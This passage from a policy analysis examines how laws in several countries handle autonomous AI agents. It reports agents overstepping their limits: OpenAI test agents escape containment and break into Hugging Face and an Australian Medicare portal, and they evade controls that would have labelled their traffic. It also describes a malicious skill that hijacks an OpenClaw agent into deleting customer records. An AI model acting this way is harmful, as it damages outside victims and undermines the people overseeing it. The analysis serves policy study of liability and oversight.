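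Regulators do better when a foreign product depends on a company they can reach. In June 2025, after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek declined to withdraw its app, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. OpenClaw users don't need an app store, so regulators can't use a similar approach against them.

A company that earns money in Europe has a reason to cooperate, but that may not be enough. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Office's new powers will help less with models that people have already downloaded. In July the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which it called the largest model with downloadable weights, and developers ranked it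 above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a blind test of coding. If the consultant in Recife ran a model like that on the rented server, ordering Moonshot to leave the European market would not affect the agent.

### Rules written for agents

Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven laws, guidelines and policy frameworks on four continents and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Most governments regulate agents under general rules for AI or software. Singapore and China have written documents specifically about agents, and the United States has begun work on standards.

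Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. China's main document on programs like OpenClaw is draft security guidance from its national cybersecurity standards committee, which Reed Smith describes in a note for multinational companies. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general framework for managing AI risks and began an initiative on agent standards in February.

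| | Singapore | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Draft guidance, alongside binding AI, data and cybersecurity laws | Voluntary framework; agent standards in preparation |
| Who should act | Organisations that deploy agents | Companies whose staff use agents | Organisations that build or use AI |
| Human approval | At set checkpoints, such as before payments or irreversible actions | A company process for approving the use of agents | Each organisation defines its own oversight |
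| Identity | Each agent has its own identity, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent | A register of approved agents, with the person responsible and what each can access | Under study |
| Logs | Record and monitor what agents do, with alerts for unusual behaviour | Record all agent actions | General advice on monitoring and documentation |

"Approval" means different things in the first two columns. Singapore's framework recommends that a person approve particular actions, and a checkpoint before irreversible changes might have saved the Stuttgart firm's files. The Chinese draft focuses more on whether the company knows the agent exists. Its register wouldn't have stopped the agent, but an investigator could have used it to find out whom to call. Singapore's identity recommendation would partly serve the same purpose. Neither document is binding, so the consultant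 was free to ignore both, even if the agent had run on a rented server in Singapore.

China's binding rules are much stricter than the draft. Companies must report security incidents within four hours of detecting them, according to Reed Smith, and sooner if the incident is major or affects critical infrastructure. A company that offers an agent to outside customers will probably have to file its algorithm and its AI service with regulators, and in practice only a company with a presence in China can do so. The maximum fine under the AI rules is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,700), but regulators can also shut a service down or revoke a business licence, which companies presumably fear more.

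China's restrictions on OpenClaw are a separate matter. In March 2026 authorities warned government bodies and state-owned companies against installing it on office computers. These were instructions from the state to its own organisations. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also warned private companies, advising them to limit agents' permissions and keep them off the open internet.

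American federal work is at an earlier stage. *The Federal Agent Regulation Gap* (Nair, 2026) forecasts that NIST's final guidance on agents will come in 2027 or later, but the article looks machine-written, so its forecast deserves caution. Osmond and Jego doubt that NIST's existing approach, which relies heavily on testing, can simply be extended. They argue that tests designed to compare a system's output with a known right answer cannot validate an agent that works out a new sequence of steps each time. That criticism is fair for tests of this kind, but a test can still establish whether an agent asks before deleting something, whatever steps led it there.

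### An appointment agent in Shanghai

Suppose a group of clinics in Singapore opens a branch in Shanghai. One agent handles appointments at both, using a model hosted in Singapore. Following the Singapore framework, the group has staff at headquarters approve unusual actions and watch the logs.

Each time the agent handles a Shanghai patient, it sends the patient's details to Singapore. Reed Smith warns that connecting an agent to a model on an overseas server may count as exporting personal data under Chinese law. If it does, the clinic would have to inform patients and get their consent, assess the impact on privacy and sign an agreement with the foreign recipient. Because medical details are sensitive, it might also need a government security assessment, a filed standard contract or a certificate. The group also exports patient data when it reads the agent's logs in Singapore, and the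 more complete the logs are, the more data it exports.

The group can avoid this by running a separate agent in Shanghai and keeping its model, supervisors and logs there. Headquarters would receive only statistics. That would probably satisfy both sets of rules, but the people in Singapore who answer for the agent could no longer see what it had done.

A lawsuit would make the conflict harder to avoid. If a patient sued in Singapore and the court ordered the group to produce the Shanghai logs, China's Data Security Law would forbid handing over data stored in China to a foreign court without Chinese approval. The group might have to disobey either the Singapore court or Chinese law. A European regulator investigating a Chinese model developer could face the same obstacle.

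### Was any international channel used after the Hugging Face breach?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, both companies were American, so the main investigation didn't need a treaty. Hugging Face went to law enforcement. Somebody had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed the intrusion, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Hugging Face also went to the press, and *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome* (Bada, 2026) reports that its chief asked OpenAI to publish the complete records of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power for the community.

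The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is the most practical of the international agreements. About 80 countries belong to it, including Germany, Brazil, Australia and the United States, but not China or Singapore. Members each run a 24-hour contact point and can ask each other to preserve data before anyone deletes it. There is no public sign that anyone used the convention to respond to the breach.

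The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime would be hard to apply to a break-in by an AI agent, because it requires states to criminalise unauthorised access to a computer only when committed "intentionally". Article 12 makes companies liable for poor supervision, but only where this allowed "a natural person" under their authority to commit an offence, so it doesn't cover poor supervision of software.

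The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It places obligations on states and gives a hacked company no claim against a developer. The convention excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The EU's AI Act has no such exception to its research exemption. A test that exposed people's private data might well meet that condition, so the convention comes closer to covering an escaped research model than the AI Act does. But each state decides how to apply the convention to private companies, and many could do so without passing a new law.

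The OECD's incident monitor did record the breach. It collects press reports, and a machine writes the summaries, which the organisation says do not represent its official views. It produced at least four entries on this one event:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gives 11 to 13 July as the dates, leaving out the agents' first actions on 9 July.
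- OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) names two victims.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) has the same date as the second entry but counts five.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents had been coordinating for months.

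A journalist could use the monitor to find coverage, but anyone who counts its entries to measure how often agents cause harm will count this breach four times.

About ten governments and the EU also run a network of national AI institutes, founded in 2024, that includes the United States, Britain, Singapore and Australia. Its members compare methods and test models, including agents, together. The network has no emergency role, and accounts of the breach don't mention it.

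The United States and China had no channel for AI incidents before Presidents Trump and Xi met in September. Axios reported that the United States announced one after the meeting, along with an AI dialogue. Little is public about what either side would have to report, and the channel also depends on companies telling their own governments first. China had meanwhile gathered 29 countries in a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which The Next Web calls "notably light on specifics".

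The best-documented cross-border contact was informal. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not pass on what it had been told. The Commission's formal inquiry came later.

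### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare website. OpenAI has confirmed this and apologised, and the government has published its correspondence. The incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach and happened three weeks earlier.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which is run by the agency Services Australia.

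The service publishes statistics, and most accounts agree that no patient's records were involved. OpenAI told the agency that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The model had read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, but also says the agents did not access individuals' medical records. The agents also entered three other government systems in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relies on the Guardian.

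OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did not write to Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in. The Chinese rule would have required a report within four hours of detection. The email went to an inbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff found it in a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

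Australia was as well connected as almost any country. It belongs to the Budapest Convention and the network of AI institutes, and it had helped write the six-agency guidance on agents, which its cyber agency, ASD (2026), was recommending to organisations in July. These ties did not get it an earlier warning, because OpenAI had the information and no agreement required OpenAI to share it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and directly with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). A smaller government might not have been able to reach Altman directly.

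OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the aftermath in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published in late September. In October, it told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The Australian government's own systems were partly at fault for the delay after 10 September. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department, finds that Australia had tested its procedures well against malicious hackers but had not designed them for a case like this one. Officials treated the email as a report of an ordinary software flaw, which it technically was. Nobody considered early on what it meant that an American company's agent had found and used the flaw. The review still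 puts most of the blame for the late disclosure on OpenAI, and calls both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, Bot Mutiny reports, citing the Guardian. When reporters asked Albanese whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. Distance was probably not the main obstacle to prosecution, since Australia's computer offences can apply to acts committed abroad when the results occur in Australia. But the basic offence of unauthorised access, section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, requires a guilty state of mind, much like its American and British counterparts, and this would have caused prosecutors the same trouble if the agent had been run from Sydney.

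On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to create a safety regulator that can impose "significant penalties" and to introduce a duty to report incidents rapidly, with legislation due in 2027 (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). It is also considering a new criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models.

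One recommendation addresses the difficulty of regulating foreign companies. The review advises the government to keep encouraging leading AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage". This is practical because a regulator can act on staff and contracts in the country. The policy also gives the government a reason to go easy on companies whose investment it wants.

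## Which proposed reforms would have changed the outcome?

Politicians and campaigners proposed many changes in 2026, including Australia's planned reporting duty, mostly in response to the laboratory break-ins. A reform would have changed the outcome of an incident if it had prevented the harm or got the victim paid.

The two test cases for the proposed reforms are the Hugging Face breach and the invented case of the florist in Cologne, who lost about €32,000 when a malicious ClawHub skill made the bookkeeper's OpenClaw agent copy and delete customer records.

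### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), the bill would amend the CFAA, the main American hacking statute, and would hold developers liable if they knew or should have known that their agents could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

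This would remove the main obstacle in the Hugging Face case, which is that nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the breach, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The bill would make that substitution unnecessary. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would be about safeguards, and OpenAI would have trouble defending its decision to restart the tests two days after staff found agents in control of an internal server. Hugging Face would probably have had a good civil claim, and the prospect of one might have delayed the restart.

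A developer also couldn't escape by never testing what its models can do, since it would be liable for what it should have known.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that amending the statute might not help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could probably solve that problem with careful drafting. The criminal penalties are harder to defend, because "should have known" is close to ordinary carelessness and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Engineers who fear prosecution may write less down and investigate fewer near misses. Congress could address this by reserving prison for reckless developers and keeping civil liability, the only part Hugging Face needs, for careless ones.

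The bill also leaves courts to decide which safeguards are "reasonable". A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would create security standards for companies to follow (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A judge could use such standards to assess whether a company's safeguards were reasonable.

The Hawley–Murphy bill would do little about the skill, even if the florist were in Sacramento. The skill's author is already a criminal under present law, and nobody knows who it is. The agent copied and deleted files using access the bookkeeper had given it, so the model needed no hacking ability. Whether the bookkeeper would be liable depends on the bill's wording, which reporters describe differently. 葉 writes that operators would be liable only if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage, while Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’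 AI agents* (2026) describes liability for reckless deployment. Installing a stranger's code unread might be reckless, but the bookkeeper did not know what the code would do.

### Liability despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc writes that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

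Hugging Face would then have to show only that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost. OpenAI has already admitted the break-in, and who knew what before the restart would no longer matter. For the Act to apply to this breach, however, its final version would have to cover financial losses and agents under test, not only released products.

The outcome for the florist depends on who counts as the developer. If it is the model company, the florist has a solvent defendant, but the company pays for harm caused by a skill it didn't choose and permissions it didn't set. Holding the Foundation liable instead would make a non-profit pay for a stranger's crime.

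#### Gabriel Weil's argument

Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for an agent's crimes, has made one of the fullest cases for strict liability. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, he argued that the law should treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. The traditional example is blasting with explosives, where someone who damages nearby houses has to pay for the damage however careful they were.

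The argument for strict liability is that a developer keeps the profits from a risky system while outsiders bear much of the risk. Negligence law corrects this only in part, because a court asks whether the defendant failed to take a particular precaution that was worth its cost. With advanced AI, a company may take every known precaution and still have a dangerous system. The danger may come from the decision to train the model at all, or to release it before anyone understood it, and courts are reluctant to second-guess such decisions. Strict liability makes the company weigh them itself, because it will pay if they turn out badly.

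Weil also proposed extra damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. The Hugging Face breach is a plausible candidate for these damages.

There is also a practical argument. A summary of a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. That fairly describes the florist's position against a model company, but it fits Hugging Face's less well because OpenAI published so much.

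#### The objections

At the Senate hearing where Ohm urged strict liability, Republicans including Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call. Economists worry, more specifically, that a developer who pays for all the harm from a system but earns only part of its benefits may hold back systems that are good for society overall.

OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were, and strict liability might discourage such tests by making companies pay for every accident during them. Supporters can reply that the rule adds costs only when containment fails, and that skipping a test makes an accident after release more likely, which the company would also have to pay for. This seems right, but only if the rule covers both testing and release.

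Some proposals make concessions to the objectors. One Future of Life Institute (2026) model bill applies strict liability only to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Neither the breach nor the florist's loss was close to catastrophic, so that bill would have changed neither outcome. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) considers giving companies immunity in exchange for safeguards. Developers would know whether they could be held liable, but anyone harmed by a company that had earned immunity would get no compensation.

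### When the operator cannot pay

Even the strictest liability rule achieves little against a defendant who cannot pay. The Institute for Law & AI argues that victims will go uncompensated if they can recover only from small, hostile actors with limited funds. The same is true of careless operators who have little money.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an operator has $20,000 in savings and runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 million in harm to other people. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. But the operator can't lose more than $20,000, so their own expected loss is 1 per cent of that, or $200 a year.

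Suppose that spending $2,000 a year on a separate machine and an approval step would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent. That would reduce the expected harm by $45,000 but the operator's own expected loss by only $180. An operator who cares only about money would not spend the $2,000. Higher damages would make no difference, because the operator already stands to lose everything.

| Who pays | Expected yearly cost without precautions | With precautions | Saving |
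|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | $200 | $20 | $180 |
| Insurer, with $500,000 of cover | $5,000 | $500 | $4,500 |
| Insurer, with $5 million of cover | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Model developer, for what the operator cannot pay | $49,800 | $4,980 | $44,820 |

If the law requires insurance, the operator pays these costs as a premium (the table leaves out the insurer's overheads and profit). Full cover costs more than this operator owns, so the operator must take precautions or stop. Even cover for a tenth of the harm makes the $2,000 worth spending, though a victim who suffered the full loss would still be about $4.5 million short.

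Making the developer liable puts the cost on a company that can spread it across its customers. If one customer in a thousand is like this operator, the developer's expected cost is about $50 a year per customer. The developer can add that to its price, or build in the approval step for everyone and reduce the expected cost to about $5.

Under the AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, deployers could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review. Deployers who expect to be dismissed would have even less reason to be careful. A product liability model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the full amount from any one of them, and they would divide it among themselves according to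 their contribution to the harm. The bill would also void contracts that push a frontier developer's liability onto smaller firms.

#### Could anybody sell the insurance?

Compulsory insurance would have helped the florist more than almost any other proposed reform. The florist already has a good claim against the bookkeeper, and an insurer would have paid it. Hugging Face would have gained less, because OpenAI can pay without insurance, and a liability policy pays out only if the policyholder is legally liable. But an insurer might have insisted on inspecting the test environment first.

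Insurers have reasons not to cover AI agents. Nobody has a reliable count of how often agents cause harm, and thousands of agents running on one model could fail in the same way at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Governments have dealt with similar risks by capping the required cover and pooling liability above the cap. American nuclear plants, for example, each carry a fixed amount of insurance and share the cost of claims above it.

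Enforcement may be the bigger problem. Police can check a car's number plate, but nobody can see that a laptop is running an agent. The model developer is the obvious party to check for insurance. It could require proof before letting an account run agents, or buy one policy for all its customers. Operators who download a model's weights and run it themselves would avoid the check.

### What volunteers would pay

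Suppose OpenClaw has 60,000 installations, close to the number of exposed ones that Censys counted in March, and one operator in a thousand matches the illustration. If the Foundation had to pay for the harm those 60 operators caused, its expected cost would be 60 × $50,000, or $3 million a year. A company could raise its prices to cover that cost, but the Foundation gives the software away, and its licence lets anyone else do the same.

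| Who must cover the harm | Cost to a volunteer maintainer | Cost to a company that publishes model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, through insurance | Little directly, though insurers may press for safer default settings | Little directly, perhaps fewer users |
| Model developer | None directly, but developers may block frameworks they consider risky | The full expected harm, with no way to watch or charge the users |
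| Framework maintainer | About $3 million a year in the illustration | None for the framework |

If unpaid maintainers faced strict liability, they would presumably stop maintaining their projects. Existing copies would stay in use, and nobody would fix their flaws. This is the best argument against strict liability for these maintainers, and it is hard to answer. Exempting non-commercial maintainers would cost victims little, because volunteer projects have little money to pay them. The exemption could still leave maintainers liable in negligence if they keep a default setting they know is dangerous.

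Companies that publish model weights deserve less sympathy, since many do it for commercial reasons. But they can't supervise or charge people who download the weights, so strict liability might end some releases. A supporter of strict liability would say that a release that does more harm than good should not happen. Strict liability might also stop releases that do more good than harm, however, because the company would have to pay for the harm while most of the benefit would go to users who pay it nothing.

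### Two changes to EU law

Reviving the withdrawn AI Liability Directive unchanged would do little for the florist. A new version would have to extend its help with evidence from high-risk agents to ordinary ones, and give victims a defendant who can pay damages. To help Hugging Face, it would also have to cover testing and purely financial loss. Even then, Hugging Face could use it only if European law applied.

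Opponents could object that directives are slow, as the late national laws on product liability show. The EU could avoid that delay with a regulation because it applies directly, but governments tend to resist EU changes to their civil law.

A narrower research exemption in the AI Act would be a smaller change. The Commission wants the Act to apply once an escaped model affects the European market, but a duty that begins with the escape comes too late to require good containment. The exemption would work better if it had conditions from the start, covering a test only while the developer keeps it isolated, monitors it live and stops it if the isolation fails. On the published facts, OpenAI would have lost the exemption by 5 July, four days before its agents first reached Hugging Face.

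University researchers might fear having to prove isolation for every harmless experiment. Lawmakers could address that concern by applying the conditions only to the most capable models. A harder problem is that the Act might not cover OpenAI's unreleased research model even without the exemption. The change would also bring Hugging Face no money and would not affect the skill.

### Would a reporting deadline have helped?

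The White House task force demanded "immediate" disclosure in October but did not specify a number of hours or say what consequences it was threatening, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

Congress has firmer proposals. Representative Lieu's office has announced a bipartisan bill that would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. The Great American AI Act, another discussion draft, would require large frontier developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office.

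The effect of a reporting deadline depends heavily on what starts the clock. A 72-hour deadline, like the one for data breaches in Europe, could run from the moment a company learns that its agents have harmed an outsider. That would have changed nothing at Hugging Face, because OpenAI learned this on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day. If companies instead had to report any serious loss of containment, whether or not an outsider had suffered, OpenAI's report would have been due on 8 July, three days after it found agents in control of an internal server. The first action against Hugging Face came early the next morning, and no regulator would have stopped it in a few hours. But agents had first reached the internet without permission in late May, and a report then would have given a regulator about six weeks.

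In Australia, the same 72-hour deadline would have produced a warning 26 days earlier. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so the warning would have been due by 15 August.

A company that must report the incidents it finds may look less hard for them. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only by searching old transcripts. Lawmakers could require live monitoring as well, and count the reporting deadline from when a competent monitor would have noticed the incident. They could also forbid regulators from treating a report made promptly as an admission of fault.

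For malicious skills, a deadline would be useful if it applied to the registry. A rule could give ClawHub 72 hours after learning that a skill steals data to warn everyone who installed it. OpenClaw could check installed skills against a published list, which would take the maintainers some programming but no legal work. The florist would still have lost the records if their agent was the first one attacked, but later victims could have removed the skill or at least changed their passwords.

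### Identifiers and logs

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act contains the most developed American proposal for registering agents, although it is mainly a competition bill. Warner's office (2026) says the bill is meant to give people's agents open and secure access to online platforms, with a duty of loyalty to the user. Under a draft summarised in FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, companies that provide these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. A platform could block an agent only if the agent is unregistered, the agent repeatedly enables malicious activity, or the user withdraws consent.

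A register of providers would tell a guesthouse owner which company's agent kept reserving the rooms. It would be less useful for OpenClaw, which has no obvious provider. An identifier would therefore also need to lead to the operator, which would have helped Scott Shambaugh most, since his attacker is still anonymous. Privacy advocates would object that people have good reasons to act anonymously online. A number plate is a reasonable model because strangers can read the number, but only an authority can look up the owner's name.

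Agent identifiers would not have changed the outcome in either test case. OpenAI's agents were breaking in with stolen credentials and had already evaded the controls that could have labelled their traffic. In the other case, the florist knew whose agent it was, but the skill's author was unidentified. Identifying the author would have required ClawHub to verify publishers, which would deter some criminals but also drive away volunteers who prefer a pseudonym.

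Mandatory logs have a similar limit, because they help after the harm. OpenAI already had transcripts, and they did not stop the breach. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended to senators that companies preserve agents' written reasoning, according to Roll Call. Lieu's bill would require companies to keep forensic records, including model weights, and Warner's draft would have providers keep real-time records that users can review.

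Logs would have been more useful to the florist, who needed to show what the agent did and whose instruction it followed. The logs would have to be stored where the agent couldn't edit them. A maintainer can add this feature with little work, but the operator then holds a second copy of everything the agent read, including other people's email. Treating an agent's reasoning as evidence also carries a risk, because a company that expects that reasoning to be used in court has a reason to train its models to write less of it down.

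### Which reforms need more than one country?

A country can act alone when the person who must pay or report is within its jurisdiction. The two liability bills would work fairly well as purely American laws, because most of the laboratories involved in these incidents are American. Foreign victims could use them too if Congress let foreigners sue. Germany could require freelancers who run agents on clients' data to carry insurance, and the florist would then be paid regardless of what other countries did.

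Any country with a large market can also impose conditions on foreign companies that want to sell there. The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name someone in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering an AI system there, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. That would save a claimant months, but they would still need to find assets to seize.

A reporting duty imposed by one country would help in some cases but not others. An American duty to inform Homeland Security would not have required anyone to warn Services Australia about Medicare. The United States could have secured that warning by itself with a duty to inform victims in any country. Australia can impose its own reporting deadline on OpenAI, which does business there, but not on a laboratory that doesn't.

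Agent identifiers would probably fail unless several large economies adopted compatible ones. If only Germany had a register, German websites would have to either turn away every foreign agent or let unregistered ones in. Compulsory logs have the same weakness in cross-border cases, since a log in Singapore is little use to a Stuttgart firm that waits a year for permission to read it.

Strict liability for published weights is the hardest reform for a country to manage alone. The country may lose its own open-weight developers while its residents keep downloading models from abroad. A German insurance law would change nothing for the consultant in Recife whose agent overwrote a German supplier's files. Brazil would have to require the insurance, or the company whose model the consultant used would have to ask for it.
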